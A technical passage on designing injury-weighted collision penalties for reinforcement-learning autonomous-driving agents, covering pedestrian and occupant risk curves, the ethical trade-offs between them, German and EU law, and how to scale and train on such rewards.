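| 70 | 0.141 | 0.672 | 0.406 | 65–80 |
| 100 | 0.585 | 0.693 | 0.543 | over 80 |

(In the last row death appears likelier than serious injury only because the band includes many crashes well below 100 km/h.)

The same gap exists for pedestrians. The AAA Foundation, an American road-safety charity, puts the risk of severe injury at 50 per cent at 31 mph (50 km/h), while Rosén and Sander put the risk of death at that speed at 8 per cent. *Impact speed and a pedestrian's risk of severe injury or death* (2013), a later version of the foundation's work, defines severe as AIS4 or above.

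The worst mistake is to use a death curve for one group and an injury curve for the other. At 50 km/h, Rosén and Sander's curve gives a pedestrian a 0.083 risk of death, and Joksch's gives an occupant 0.037 at the same delta-v, so the pedestrian counts about twice as much. If a designer reads Porav and Newman's phrase "severe injury" literally and uses the table's injury risk of 0.279 for the occupant instead, the occupant counts more than three times as much as the pedestrian. The agent will then learn to protect the occupant over the pedestrian, even though the pedestrian is more likely to die.

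AIS scores are ranks, so a grade 4 injury isn't twice as bad as a grade 2, and a designer can't simply add or average them. The usual solution is to value each grade as a fraction of a death. Government agencies do this when they compare the benefits of a safety rule with its cost, and the US Department of Transportation has an official set of such weights. If $P_{2+}$, $P_{3+}$ and $P_F$ are the risks of an injury of grade 2 or worse, of grade 3 or worse, and of death, the expected harm is

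$$H = w_2\,(P_{2+} - P_{3+}) + w_3\,(P_{3+} - P_F) + P_F$$

where $w_2$ is the weight of a moderate injury and $w_3$ that of a survivable injury of grade 3 or worse. The subtractions prevent double counting, and they work only if all three curves come from the same data.

### Newer curves for pedestrians

Campolettano and colleagues publish a set that meets this condition. They adapted it from work by Lubbe and colleagues on German crashes up to 2020 and averaged it over the ages of American pedestrians:

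$$P_{2+} = \frac{1}{1+e^{1.824-0.060v}} \qquad P_{3+} = \frac{1}{1+e^{4.257-0.073v}} \qquad P_F = \frac{1}{1+e^{7.000-0.087v}}$$

The death curve is close to Rosén and Sander's. The curve for at least moderate injury has a serious fault, because it gives a 14 per cent risk when the car isn't moving.

American roads have taller vehicles, and Monfort and Mueller (2024), in *A modern injury risk curve for pedestrian injury in the United States*, fitted new curves to 202 crashes there, nearly all from 2015 to 2022. Their formula for death, for a pedestrian of average age and sex, is

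$$P_F = \frac{1}{1+e^{3.280-0.123(v-42.79)-0.047(h-85.25)}}$$

where $h$ is the height of the hood's leading edge in centimetres. The two numbers in brackets are the sample averages. They are easy to overlook, because the paper prints them in a table apart from the formula. A programmer who forgets to subtract the average speed gets a 95 per cent risk of death at 50 km/h instead of 8 per cent.

The next table compares the pedestrian curves, with Monfort and Mueller's at average hood height.

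| Impact speed (km/h) | Death, Rosén and Sander | Death, Campolettano and colleagues | Death, Monfort and Mueller | Serious or worse, Campolettano and colleagues | Serious or worse, Monfort and Mueller |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.001 | 0.029 | 0.031 |
| 30 | 0.015 | 0.012 | 0.008 | 0.112 | 0.165 |
| 50 | 0.083 | 0.066 | 0.084 | 0.353 | 0.549 |
| 70 | 0.354 | 0.287 | 0.517 | 0.701 | 0.882 |
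| 100 | 0.891 | 0.846 | 0.977 | 0.954 | 0.991 |

Monfort and Mueller attribute most of the difference between the two countries to vehicle height. When they set the hood at 75 cm, the median for cars in their sample, their curves came close to the German ones. At 109 cm, the median for pickup trucks, the risk of serious injury was much higher, but mainly in fast impacts. At 24 km/h the risk was 9.4 per cent for the car and 10.8 per cent for the pickup, and at 56 km/h it was 52 per cent for the car and 90 per cent for the pickup.

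The effect of hood height on deaths is less certain. Monfort and Mueller's coefficient implies that an extra 10 cm raises the odds of death by about 60 per cent, but the margin of error includes no effect. Robinson et al. (2025), in *Do sports utility vehicles and light truck vehicles cause more severe injuries*, cite studies that put the increase at 22 per cent for pedestrians in the United States and 27 per cent for vulnerable road users in Belgium. The designer can easily include hood height with any of these figures, because the agent drives one known vehicle whose hood height is constant.

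Trucks and buses need their own injury-risk curve. Schubert, Babisch and colleagues, in *Passenger and heavy vehicle collisions with pedestrians*, developed injury models for automated fleets from GIDAS crashes between 1999 and 2021. They found that heavy vehicles were more likely than passenger vehicles to cause serious injuries at low speeds. The underside of the vehicle caused 20 per cent of the worst injuries in heavy-vehicle collisions, against 6 per cent in passenger-vehicle collisions. The heavy-vehicle sample is small, with 87 frontal impacts against 2,524 for passenger vehicles, but training a bus on a passenger-car curve would set the penalty too low for slow collisions, where it is already lowest.

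Schubert and colleagues also include children, whom most other researchers leave out. They found that children were at higher risk than young adults and that the oldest pedestrians were at the highest risk of serious injury. Rosén and Sander's sample starts at age 15 and Monfort and Mueller's at 16, so the estimate for the child in Santa Monica is based on crashes involving adult pedestrians. Among Monfort and Mueller's adults, the odds of serious injury rise by about 3 per cent with each year of age, so they are more than twice as high at 72 as at 42. Everyone's age is available in a simulator, but a real car would have to estimate it, and the law may restrict the car's use of age or sex. Using an average over the local population is therefore easier.

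### How much changes when the curve changes

The two choices from the last section show how swapping injury-risk curves changes the car's behaviour. The first is how many impacts at 10 km/h are as bad as one at 40 km/h. The second is how likely a miss must be before the car swerves at 60 km/h, when braking would certainly end in an impact at 30 km/h. The weighted row uses Campolettano and colleagues' three curves with round, illustrative weights of 0.05 for a moderate injury and 0.15 for a survivable injury of grade 3 or worse.

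| Penalty | Impacts at 10 km/h equal to one at 40 km/h | Chance of a miss above which the car swerves |
|---|---|---|
| Death, Rosén and Sander | 14 | 92% |
| Death, Campolettano and colleagues | 13 | 92% |
| Death, Monfort and Mueller | 39 | 97% |
| Serious or worse, Campolettano and colleagues | 7 | 79% |
| Serious or worse, Monfort and Mueller | 11 | 78% |
| Moderate or worse, Campolettano and colleagues | 3 | 42% |
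| Weighted harm | 5 | 79% |

With a 50% chance of a miss, the car brakes under every penalty here except the one for moderate injury or worse. The decision to brake is therefore the same across countries, decades and injury grades from serious to death. But the exchange rate for slow contacts ranges from 3 to 39, and it differs by a factor of three even among the three death curves.

Replacing Joksch's exponent of 4 with Evans's 3.54 raises the occupant penalty by about half at a delta-v of 50 km/h. At 10 km/h, the penalty triples but is still tiny.

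Changing the curve also changes the overall size of the penalty. For a pedestrian impact at 50 km/h, the penalty is 0.083 on Rosén and Sander's curve and 0.549 on Monfort and Mueller's curve for serious injury, nearly seven times as much. At 10 km/h, it is about twelve times as much. If the reward function also includes terms for progress or comfort, the designer has to rebalance them against the collision penalty after changing curves.

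## Weighing pedestrians against occupants

A pedestrian steps out in front of a car travelling at 50 km/h, too close for braking to help. The car can either hit the pedestrian or swerve into a wall. In this example, it hits either one at 50 km/h, and the wall stops it completely, so delta-v is also 50 km/h. Under Porav and Newman's reward 2, the penalty is 0.083 for hitting the pedestrian and 0.037 per occupant for hitting the wall. An agent that has learned this reward well swerves into the wall if the car carries one person (0.037) or two (0.073), but hits the pedestrian if it carries three (0.110).

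### An exchange rate that nobody chose

Nobody decided that a pedestrian should count for more than two occupants and less than three. Rosén and Sander were describing German pedestrians, and Joksch was describing American drivers. Porav and Newman added the two formulas together and offered the result as a framework, not as "a judgment call on the correct way to measure accident severity". Adding them still fixes an exchange rate, and the rate changes with speed:

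| Speed (km/h) | Risk to the pedestrian | Risk to each occupant at the wall | Occupants equal to one pedestrian | The car hits the pedestrian if it carries at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.0025 | 0.00006 | 42 | 43 |
| 20 | 0.006 | 0.0009 | 6.5 | 7 |
| 30 | 0.015 | 0.005 | 3.1 | 4 |
| 50 | 0.083 | 0.037 | 2.3 | 3 |
| 70 | 0.354 | 0.141 | 2.5 | 3 |
| 100 | 0.891 | 0.585 | 1.5 | 2 |

At town speeds the car's body protects its occupants well, so the agent crashes the car to avoid hitting a pedestrian. At 100 km/h the car protects them much less, and the agent hits the pedestrian if two people are on board. The same rates determine what the agent does when it might miss the pedestrian. At 50 km/h with one person on board, it steers into the wall if the chance of hitting the pedestrian exceeds 44 per cent. With two on board, the chance must exceed 88 per cent.

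Small technical changes move these thresholds. With Campolettano and colleagues' newer death curve, the pedestrian's risk at 50 km/h is 0.066, and two occupants are enough to outweigh it. Using Evans's exponent has the same effect, because it raises the risk per occupant to 0.054. So does assuming that the car bounces back from the wall at more than about 3 per cent of its impact speed. A designer might make any of these changes only to improve the physics or update the data, but the change would also affect whom the car spares.

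Reward 1 penalizes a collision by the number of people involved. At every speed, an agent carrying one person is therefore indifferent between hitting the pedestrian and hitting the wall, and an agent carrying two or more hits the pedestrian. At 10 km/h, a car carrying two people would hit the pedestrian to spare its occupants a minor impact, although the pedestrian's risk of death is 21 times the occupants' combined risk. These results assume that occupants count as "involved" only when the car hits the wall. If they also count when the car hits a pedestrian, which Porav and Newman's definition allows, the penalty for hitting the pedestrian is always one point larger than the penalty for hitting the wall, so the agent always hits the wall. With a flat penalty per collision, the agent is indifferent however many people it carries.

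### The rider with the helmet

Noah Goodall and Patrick Lin, who write on the ethics of automated driving, raised an objection to minimising total injury. Suppose a car must hit one of two motorcyclists, and only one is wearing a helmet. The rider with the helmet is more likely to survive, so a car that minimises injury would hit that rider because they had taken a precaution.

Reward 2 has no input for helmets, so it can't produce this exact result. Delta-v creates a similar problem among cars, though. Suppose an empty 1,500 kg robotaxi must hit either a 1,000 kg car or a 2,500 kg car at a closing speed of 50 km/h, and each has one person inside. The risk of death is 0.0047 in the light car and 0.0007 in the heavy one, so the taxi hits the heavy one. Its owner may have bought it for protection. (With one passenger in the taxi the choice reverses, because hitting the heavy car is worse for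 the passenger.)

One reply is that people would still have good reason to wear helmets, because a car rarely has to choose between two riders and a helmet helps in every other crash. This addresses the worry about incentives but not the complaint about fairness. A uniform penalty addresses that complaint by making the agent indifferent between the two riders, but the agent may well then hit the one more likely to die.

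A designer can also leave out the input and use one curve for all motorcyclists. This is somewhat less accurate but avoids singling out careful riders. The case for ignoring mass is weaker. Mass changes the risk far more in collisions between cars, and a heavy car also endangers everyone it might hit, so it seems less unfair for its occupants to bear more of the risk.

### Spreading the risk

Another objection to minimising total harm applies even when everyone is equally careful. Suppose one manoeuvre gives a single cyclist a 9 per cent risk of death, and another gives five cyclists a 2 per cent risk each. The totals are 0.09 and 0.10 expected deaths, so an agent trained to minimise total harm picks the first, which puts all the risk on one person. Many people would accept a slightly higher total to avoid that.

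Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2022), in *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, turned this concern into formulas. Their software is a planner and does not learn a policy by trial and error. At every time step it generates many possible paths, estimates the risk each path creates for each road user, and follows the path with the lowest cost. The risk $R_i$ to person $i$ is the probability of a collision times the harm $H_i$, taken at the moment along the path when this product is highest. They define harm as the probability of a serious injury or worse (MAIS3+) and estimate it with separate curves for people inside and outside vehicles, fitted to American crash records.

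They decline to judge whether death is worse than a lifelong disability. In practice, their risk formulation counts the two equally because both are grade 3 or above. Li and Okhrin base their agent's cost on the same formulation.

For $n$ road users, four of the principles enter the cost as

$$J = w_B\,\frac{1}{n}\sum_i R_i \;+\; w_E\,\overline{|R_i - R_j|} \;+\; w_M\,\big(\max_i H_i\big)^{\gamma} \;-\; w_B\sum_i r_i R_i$$

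The bar means an average over all pairs of people, the $w$ are weights, and $r_i$ is person $i$'s share of responsibility for the danger. A fifth principle caps risk, and the planner applies it as a filter before computing the cost.

The first term, least total risk, is the same idea as reward 2, except that it divides by the number of road users. The division makes no difference within one time step, because every path has the same people around it. A designer should leave it out of a training penalty, though, because it would make the penalty for hitting a pedestrian a tenth as large on a street with twenty people as on a street with two.

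**Equal risk.** The second term penalises differences in risk between people. At the wall it always favours the pedestrian, because hitting the pedestrian creates a gap of 0.083 and hitting the wall creates one of 0.037. If total risk and equality have equal weights and the risks come from reward 2's curves, the car spares the pedestrian when it carries up to four people, instead of up to two.

Equality has a well-known defect, which philosophers call levelling down. Suppose a pedestrian faces a risk of 0.08 and a passenger faces none. Raising the passenger's risk to 0.04, with no benefit to the pedestrian, increases the average risk from 0.04 to 0.06 but cuts the gap from 0.08 to 0.04. With equal weights, the sum of these two terms falls from 0.12 to 0.10, so together they favour the path that endangers the passenger. Geisslinger and colleagues used equal weights in their tests. The problem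 disappears if the weight on equality is at most half the weight on average risk.

The gap also depends on people whom the car never touches, so a designer can't add it to a penalty that covers only the victims of an impact. A simpler way to discourage concentrated risk is to square each person's risk before adding. This never rewards pointless danger, and at 50 km/h it makes one pedestrian count as much as five occupants. However, it almost eliminates the penalty for slow contacts. About 200 impacts at 10 km/h would carry the same total penalty as one at 40 km/h, compared with 14 without squaring.

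The third term, **protection of the worst off**, depends only on the worst injury anyone might suffer, however unlikely. The exponent $\gamma \geq 1$ shrinks the term to compensate for leaving out probability. An equivalent collision penalty would count only the risk to the most endangered person instead of summing the risks to everyone. The car would then choose to hit the wall at 50 km/h however many people it carried. For a minibus carrying twelve people, with the same occupant curve, that would mean 0.44 expected deaths instead of 0.083. Few designers would want this rule without also including a term for total risk.

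The last term, responsibility, discounts the risk to people who caused the danger. The planner calculates where each road user could physically and legally be at each moment. If a collision would happen outside a road user's area, that person bears some responsibility for it. Drivers always bear a small share, because heavy and fast vehicles bring more danger to the road.

In a penalty, this principle multiplies each person's injury risk by $1-r_i$, and even a modest discount can change the agent's choice. With two people in the car, the agent hits the pedestrian instead of the wall if the pedestrian's $r$ is above 0.12. With one person, $r$ must exceed 0.56. Geisslinger and colleagues concede that software can't tell a careless pedestrian from one who is running for their life. The penalty would also discount the injury risk of a child who runs out from behind a parked car, unless the designer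 made an exception.

The formula also needs a correction, because its first term averages over road users while its last term adds them up. With ten people around, each person's risk enters the average at a tenth of its value, so any $r$ above 0.1 makes that person's net weight in these two terms negative, and the cost falls as the car puts them at greater risk. Dividing the last sum by $n$ as well prevents this, which Geisslinger and colleagues intended the shared weight $w_B$ to do.

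The planner sets a maximum acceptable risk and rejects any path above it as long as a better one exists. A car behind a group of cyclists, for example, stays there if overtaking would exceed this cap. Geisslinger and colleagues leave the value of the cap to public debate. The nearest equivalent in reinforcement learning is a cost limit. The cap applies to every manoeuvre, whereas a cost limit usually applies to an average over many runs, so a policy can respect it and still occasionally take a large risk.

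When no path passes, the planner drops comfort and travel time from its cost function, leaving only risk. This is worth copying in a reward function because it removes the incentive, described earlier, to avoid hard braking just before an unavoidable impact.

Geisslinger and colleagues compared their planner with a selfish one, which accounts only for the risk to its own car, and a standard one, which ignores risk. They ran all three through 2,000 simulated scenes and looked at the 100 highest risks for each group of road users. Their planner put others at considerably lower risk than the selfish planner did, especially pedestrians and cyclists, and the risk to its own car was similar.

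The crash results were less clear, since vulnerable road users suffered about as much harm under both planners. Crashes were few, and the simulated traffic did not react to the car, so Geisslinger and colleagues left the responsibility term out of the test. *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (2026) takes up the same contrast with a more flexible planner, which lets the car switch between minimising its own risk and minimising the risk to any other road user.

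### Extra weight for people outside the car

A designer may want to give pedestrians more weight than the curves do by multiplying each pedestrian's risk by some factor. The factor must exceed 2.2 for the car to spare the pedestrian at 50 km/h when it carries five people. Crash data can't show whether 2.2 is right. The curves already account for people on foot being easier to hurt, so any extra weight has to rest on an argument about fairness.

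The usual argument for giving pedestrians more weight is that passengers chose the ride and benefit from it, while the pedestrian gains nothing from the trip and endangers almost nobody. Geisslinger and colleagues add that there would be hardly any traffic deaths without motor vehicles. But some passengers are children who had no say, and one may reasonably hold that a passenger's death is as bad as a pedestrian's. Commercial pressure also favors protecting passengers. Geisslinger and colleagues cite a 2016 survey in which people had a personal incentive to ride in cars that protect their passengers above all else.

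A higher penalty for hitting pedestrians also gives the agent more reason to slow down near every crossing. This probably affects many more people than the rare cases where the car must hit either a pedestrian or a wall.

### What the law requires

Germany wrote rules for unavoidable crashes into its Road Traffic Act. Under section 1e of the Act, which the Bundesministerium der Justiz publishes as the *Straßenverkehrsgesetz (StVG)* (2003) and which parliament last amended in May 2026, a car that drives itself without a driver needs an accident-avoidance system that meets three conditions:

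- Its design must aim to avoid and reduce damage.
- If it can't avoid harming one legally protected interest or another, it must consider how important each is, and human life has the highest priority.
- If it can't avoid endangering one human life or another, it must not weight them further by personal characteristics.

A fixed penalty that does not reward braking before an unavoidable impact fits poorly with the duty to reduce damage. The priority for life may conflict with penalties that add up different injuries. With the illustrative weight of 0.15 from the last section, seven survivable serious injuries outweigh one death. The Act does not settle whether a car may cause one death to avoid seven such injuries, and a penalty based on deaths alone avoids the question.

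The European Union's rules for approving fully automated vehicles are similar but go further. Annex II of *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) prohibits "any weighting on the basis of personal characteristics of humans" when a risk to one life or another is unavoidable. It also says that protecting life outside the vehicle "shall not be subordinated" to protecting life inside it, and that the car's strategy "should" take the vulnerability of road users into account. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) updated the rules in March 2026, mainly for automated parking, and did not change these clauses. Germany accepts an EU approval in place of a national one but still requires the car to meet section 1e.

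According to Koopman and Widen, two American specialists in automated vehicle safety, the German government's ethics commission proposed in 2017 to prohibit any logic for deciding which particular road users to harm in an unavoidable crash. Taken literally, this proposal would rule out an agent that chooses between the pedestrian and the wall by comparing risks. The Act passed later is narrower, since it restricts only the grounds for the choice.

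A newer text is more general. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that a United Nations forum adopted the first international regulation for driverless systems on June 24, 2026. The regulation's overall standard is that these systems must be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver, but it does not specify how to weigh harm to a pedestrian against harm to a passenger.

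Britain's Department for Transport published ten draft principles the same month in *Automated vehicles* (2026), none of which covers the weighing of lives. Under one principle, cars should minimise risk to occupants and other road users without disproportionately increasing it for any group. Under another, they should take particular care around those most at risk. The consultation ran until September 9, and the final version is due to go before Parliament in 2027, according to BIBA (2026), the British insurance brokers' association. Reward 1 could conflict with the principle on disproportionate risk, because a car with two people on board would shift danger onto pedestrians even at 10 km/h.

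### Age and place

According to Monfort and Mueller's figures, an impact that gives a 42-year-old pedestrian a 50% risk of serious injury gives a 72-year-old a risk of about 70%. If an agent using an age-adjusted injury curve had to hit one of them, it would therefore hit the younger one.

This age-adjusted curve probably breaches both the German and the EU rule, because it would make the choice of whom to hit depend on age, even though it doesn't openly assign different values to lives. A designer could argue that every life still counts equally and that age, like speed, is used only to predict injury. The EU's instruction to consider vulnerability offers some support for this defence. But the same annex explains "vulnerable road users" as pedestrians, cyclists and the like, which suggests that vulnerability refers to how people travel, not how old they are. The vulnerability clause is also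 only a recommendation, whereas the ban on weighting is mandatory and covers "any" weighting. Comenius Blog's *Top priority*, from a law faculty in Bratislava, interprets the ban as covering different values for lives by age, gender or disability.

Taking age into account is less of a problem in ordinary driving. Slowing down near a school does not trade one life for another, and the British draft explicitly mentions children and older adults. But the same reward function trains both ordinary driving and choices between people. Hiding people's ages from the agent isn't a reliable fix, because even a silhouette shows that someone is a child. It is safer to base the penalty on a population average for everybody, so that the agent gains no reward by telling people apart. Geisslinger and colleagues also exclude age and gender from their harm model, partly to comply with the law.

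Being inside or outside a car is hardly a personal characteristic, and Section 1e has no clause about it. Under the EU clause, a designer may give extra weight to people outside the car but not to its passengers.

It is less clear whether reward 2 complies when it favours hitting the pedestrian to save three passengers. It probably does, because it gives the same weight to the same risk for pedestrians and occupants. A regulator who looked only at the outcome might disagree, but a multiplier above 2.2 would remove most of the doubt for an ordinary five-seat car at 50 km/h.

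A discount for pedestrians at fault is riskier, because it lowers the value placed on a life outside the car but not on a passenger's life. Combining a death curve for pedestrians with a serious-injury curve for occupants, the mistake described in the last section, has the same effect and is hard to reconcile with the EU clause even if the designer did not intend it.

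## Setting the size of the penalty and training on it

The relative weights on pedestrians and occupants determine how one person's injury compares with another's. If the car is also rewarded for making progress, the designer must choose how much progress counts as equal to an injury.

Porav and Newman could ignore the penalty's overall scale because their reward consisted only of a collision term. Multiplying such a penalty by 165 multiplies every policy's expected return by 165, which doesn't change how the policies rank. If the reward has a second term, the ranking depends on the ratio between the two terms.

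In *DriveVLM-RL*, Huang, Sheng and colleagues (2026) trained agents on twelve reward functions in the same simulated town. One agent lost a point per collision and earned nothing for driving, and it travelled an average of 1.5 metres on the test routes. Another earned points for speed and lost points for collisions under a hand-tuned penalty. It was the fastest of the twelve, at 24 km/h, and averaged one collision for every two routes, at an impact speed of 16 km/h.

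### The indifference point

The gamble test that Knox and colleagues propose can also show how much danger a reward function tolerates over whole trips. Imagine three trips: the car stays parked, reaches its destination, or crashes halfway there. Some mixture of successes and crashes has the same average return as staying parked:

$$G_{idle} = p\,G_{succ} + (1-p)\,G_{crash}$$

Here $p$ is the share of trips that succeed. For every crash there are $p/(1-p)$ completed trips, plus the half trip that ended in the crash. On a route of length $L$, the distance per collision is therefore

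$$D = \left(\frac{p}{1-p} + \frac{1}{2}\right)L$$

$D$ is the indifference point, the distance between collisions at which a policy scores the same as a parked car. A policy scores better than a parked car only if it drives further than $D$ between collisions. If $D$ is low, the reward function favours even very bad driving over staying parked.

Knox and colleagues could do the calculation for nine of the ten published reward functions they examined closely. Seven of the nine give the trip that ends in a crash a higher score than staying parked, so driving scores higher than parking however often the car crashes. In one of them, the car earns about 50 points a second at its best speed and loses 10 for a collision, as much as it earns in a fifth of a second.

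The other two have indifference points of 0.11 km and 1.02 km. For comparison, Knox and colleagues estimated how far American drivers aged 16 and 17 travel between police-reported collisions, then divided that distance by 37 to represent a drunk driver of that age. None of the nine reward functions requires the car to drive more safely than this drunk driver. Even under the strictest, driving would still score higher than not driving if the car crashed 2,000 times as often as the drunk driver.

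The strictest reward function is an earlier version of Cai and Hsu's, with the same collision penalty of $-1000(v^2+0.5)$. Knox and colleagues assumed a crash at the car's average speed of 1.35 m/s, about 5 km/h. (The crash return they print, −515.71, is for a collision at zero speed, but their result fits the correct value of about −2,342.) At the car's top speed of 6 m/s, the same calculation gives an indifference point of about 16 km. A reward function whose penalty rises with speed has a different indifference point for every impact speed.

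The collision term can be misleading on its own. The earlier version subtracted 0.1 points for each time step of delay, so a contact at a standstill was as bad as 5,000 steps of delay. Cai and Hsu later kept the collision formula but subtracted 4 points for each step at a standstill, which made the same contact as bad as 125 of those steps.

### From 1,000 kilometres to six

Suppose the agent earns 0.001 points per kilometre, a parked car scores zero, and every collision subtracts 1 point. The indifference point, where driving and staying parked score the same, is 1/0.001 = 1,000 km per collision, whatever the length of the route. If the designer changes only the penalty, replacing the uniform one with the pedestrian curve from Porav and Newman's reward 2, a pedestrian impact at 20 km/h subtracts 0.006 points and the indifference point for such impacts falls to about 6 km. The designer has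 to multiply the new penalty by about 165 to bring the indifference point back to 1,000 km.

| Impact speed (km/h) | Indifference point, curve alone (km) | Indifference point, curve × 165 (km) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.5 | 408 |
| 20 | 6.1 | 1,000 |
| 30 | 15 | 2,440 |
| 40 | 36 | 5,870 |
| 60 | 182 | 30,100 |

A trained agent may crash less often than the indifference point allows, because it avoids any collision whose penalty exceeds the reward for the progress it would give up. But the same ratio determines those smaller decisions. Under the uniform penalty, the agent gives up a kilometre of progress to lower the chance of a collision by more than 0.1 percentage points. Under the curve without a multiplier, it accepts a 16 per cent chance of hitting someone at 20 km/h to avoid losing that kilometre.

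The right multiplier depends on which impact speed the designer uses to set it. Matching 1,000 km at an impact speed of 10 km/h takes a multiplier of 404, and the penalty for an impact at 60 km/h is then 74 points. The designer could instead match the average penalty over the collisions the agent is likely to have, but that average changes as the agent learns to brake.

A better way to choose is to express everything in money, as Knox and colleagues suggest. They note that the US Department of Transportation valued a statistical life at $11.6 million in 2020. Governments use such figures to decide how much to spend on reducing small risks of death. A penalty based on the death curve suits this method because it already measures expected deaths, so the multiplier is the dollar value of one death converted to points. To set a uniform penalty this way, the designer must first assume an average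 collision severity.

If we value a kilometre of travel at one dollar for illustration, 0.001 points equal one dollar and a multiplier of 165 values a death at $165,000. Matching the official figure requires a multiplier of 11,600, which puts the indifference point at about 70,000 km for impacts at 20 km/h and 2.1 million km for impacts at 60 km/h.

Designers usually set reward weights by trial and error. All eight research groups that told Knox and colleagues how they had chosen their rewards had adjusted the weights until the agent drove acceptably. Weights found this way suit the learning algorithm and length of training that the designer used, and may fail with others.

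The practical argument for a small penalty is that an agent crashes constantly early in training. If each crash carries a very large penalty, the agent learns to stay parked, which is the right choice given how badly it drives, and it never improves. Knox and colleagues answer that a designer can start from a policy that already drives tolerably well, or begin with a small collision weight and raise it to the true value as the agent gets better. Either way, the final reward function still reflects what the designer wants.

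### Few collisions, and fewer fast ones

Even a well-chosen penalty is hard to learn from if the agent rarely incurs it. *Safe, Multi-Agent, Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2016) illustrates this with a simple model in which an ordinary run scores between −1 and 1 and a run with an accident scores $-r$. If a fraction $p$ of runs end in an accident, accidents lower the expected score by $pr$. When $pr$ is much smaller than 1, the agent may gain more from reckless driving than it loses in accidents. To hold accidents to a rate of $p$, the designer therefore needs $r$ much larger than $1/p$.

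A large $r$ makes the scores very noisy. Their variance is approximately

$$\operatorname{Var}[R] \approx p\,r^2$$

If $p = 10^{-9}$, as in their example, and $r$ is only $10^9$, the variance is about a billion and the standard deviation about 32,000, although ordinary runs differ by at most 2 points. Measuring a policy's average score to within 0.1 would take about $10^{11}$ runs, and the agent would drive a billion runs on average before its first accident. The usual remedy for noisy scores is to subtract a baseline, an estimate of the typical score, but Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues point out that the baseline would be just as hard to estimate.

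This problem affects both kinds of penalty, but injury weighting makes it worse because a few fast collisions then account for most of the total penalty. If nine in ten pedestrian impacts happen at 20 km/h and one in ten at 60 km/h, the faster impacts account for 77 per cent of the expected deaths on the pedestrian curve.

Training has to estimate a policy's total penalty from the collisions that occur. If collisions are independent and the expected number is $n$, the relative error of the estimate is

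$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\cdot\frac{\overline{s^2}}{\bar{s}^{\,2}}}$$

where $\bar{s}$ is the average penalty per collision and $\overline{s^2}$ is the average of its square. Under a uniform penalty the second fraction is 1, so 100 collisions give an error of 10 per cent. In this example $\bar{s}$ is 0.0237 and $\overline{s^2}$ is 0.00336, so the fraction is 6.0. The same 100 collisions give an error of 24 per cent, and the agent needs about 600 to get back to 10 per cent.

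Multiplying the penalty by a constant doesn't change this, because it scales the error and the total equally. With impacts at 20 and 60 km/h, the factor can't exceed 8, whatever the proportion of each, and with impacts at 10 and 60 km/h it can't exceed 19. Drawing deaths at random instead of penalizing the risk of death would require 42 times as many collisions as a uniform penalty. A factor of six adds noticeably to computing time, but the general rarity of collisions adds much more, and a precise count of impacts is of little use to a designer who wants to prevent deaths.

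Penalties that rise steeply with speed also make the critic harder to train, because its estimate has to change sharply as the car nears a collision, and neural networks fit smooth functions more easily. Cai and Hsu ran into this problem and split the estimate into two parts, one for speed and smoothness and one for collisions, which the program learns separately and then adds together. The split is exact because the total reward is the sum of the separate rewards. A designer can use it with an injury-based penalty too, though it makes the network more complicated.

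### Adding a fixed charge

A combined penalty adds a fixed amount $c$ to the injury risk. This weakens the incentive to nudge people aside and makes slow collisions more useful for learning. The next table uses the pedestrian curve and the same mixture of nine slow impacts to one fast one. Its middle columns cover the earlier choices between slow and fast impacts, and between swerving at 60 km/h and braking to a guaranteed impact at 30 km/h.

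| Fixed charge per person struck | Impacts at 10 km/h equal to one at 40 km/h | Chance of a miss above which the car swerves | Collisions needed, compared with a uniform penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14 | 92% | 6.0 times |
| 0.01 | 3.7 | 87% | 3.5 times |
| 0.05 | 1.6 | 72% | 1.5 times |
| 0.15 | 1.2 | 50% | 1.1 times |
| Uniform penalty only | 1 | 0% | 1 |

Adding a fixed penalty of $c = 0.05$ for each contact removes most of the extra noise, and the car still brakes when it has a 50% chance of a miss. However, the total penalty no longer measures expected deaths. Twenty contacts that hurt nobody count as much as one death, which seems too harsh. A value of 0.01 is easier to defend as a rough allowance for the minor injuries that a death curve leaves out.

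The effect of an added penalty also depends on whether it applies per collision or per person. In the earlier example, a car with two people on board must hit either a pedestrian or a wall at 50 km/h. Under reward 2 it hits the wall, because the penalty is 0.073 for the wall and 0.083 for the pedestrian. A fixed penalty per collision adds the same amount to both options, so the car still hits the wall. Adding 0.05 per person raises the penalty to 0.173 for the wall and 0.133 for the pedestrian, so the car hits the pedestrian. The per-person version therefore brings back some of the bias of reward 1.

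Published designs vary widely in how much of the penalty they fix. In Cai and Hsu's formula the fixed part is about 1 per cent of the penalty at top speed. Abouelazm and colleagues, in *Balancing Progress and Safety*, use

$$-50\left(0.5 + 0.5\,\frac{v}{v_{max}}\right)$$

where $v_{max}$ is 6 m/s. Half of the top-speed penalty is fixed, so the fastest possible crash costs only twice as much as a touch at a standstill. This is close to a uniform penalty and should be nearly as easy to learn from, but it gives the agent little reason to brake before a crash it can't avoid.

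### Replaying collisions and staging new ones

Many agents learn from a memory of past steps, and a designer can have the program sample collisions from that memory more often. Shen and colleagues' agent, for example, drives for at most 1,000 steps per run and learns from 128 stored steps at a time. If one full-length run in ten ended in a collision, about one stored step in 10,000 would contain one. About one random batch in 78 would then include a collision. If one collision in ten were fast, about one batch in 780 would include a fast collision.

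Replaying collisions more often than other steps makes them look more likely than they are. If a manoeuvre ends in a collision once in a hundred times and the program replays collisions ten times as often as other steps, the manoeuvre appears to fail 9 per cent of the time, and the agent becomes much more cautious than the designer intended. The designer can correct this by giving each replayed collision a tenth of the normal weight, which restores the right average while still spreading the collision's effect over more updates. But replay adds no new information. An agent with five fast impacts in its memory trains on those five repeatedly, and may learn the details of those scenes instead of how to brake.

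Fresh collisions are more useful, and a simulator can produce them on demand by starting the run just before the danger. Porav and Newman did this by handing control to the agent at most 1.5 seconds before a likely crash. The argument about billions of runs largely does not apply to this method, because it depends on the agent meeting accidents only as often as a safe car would.

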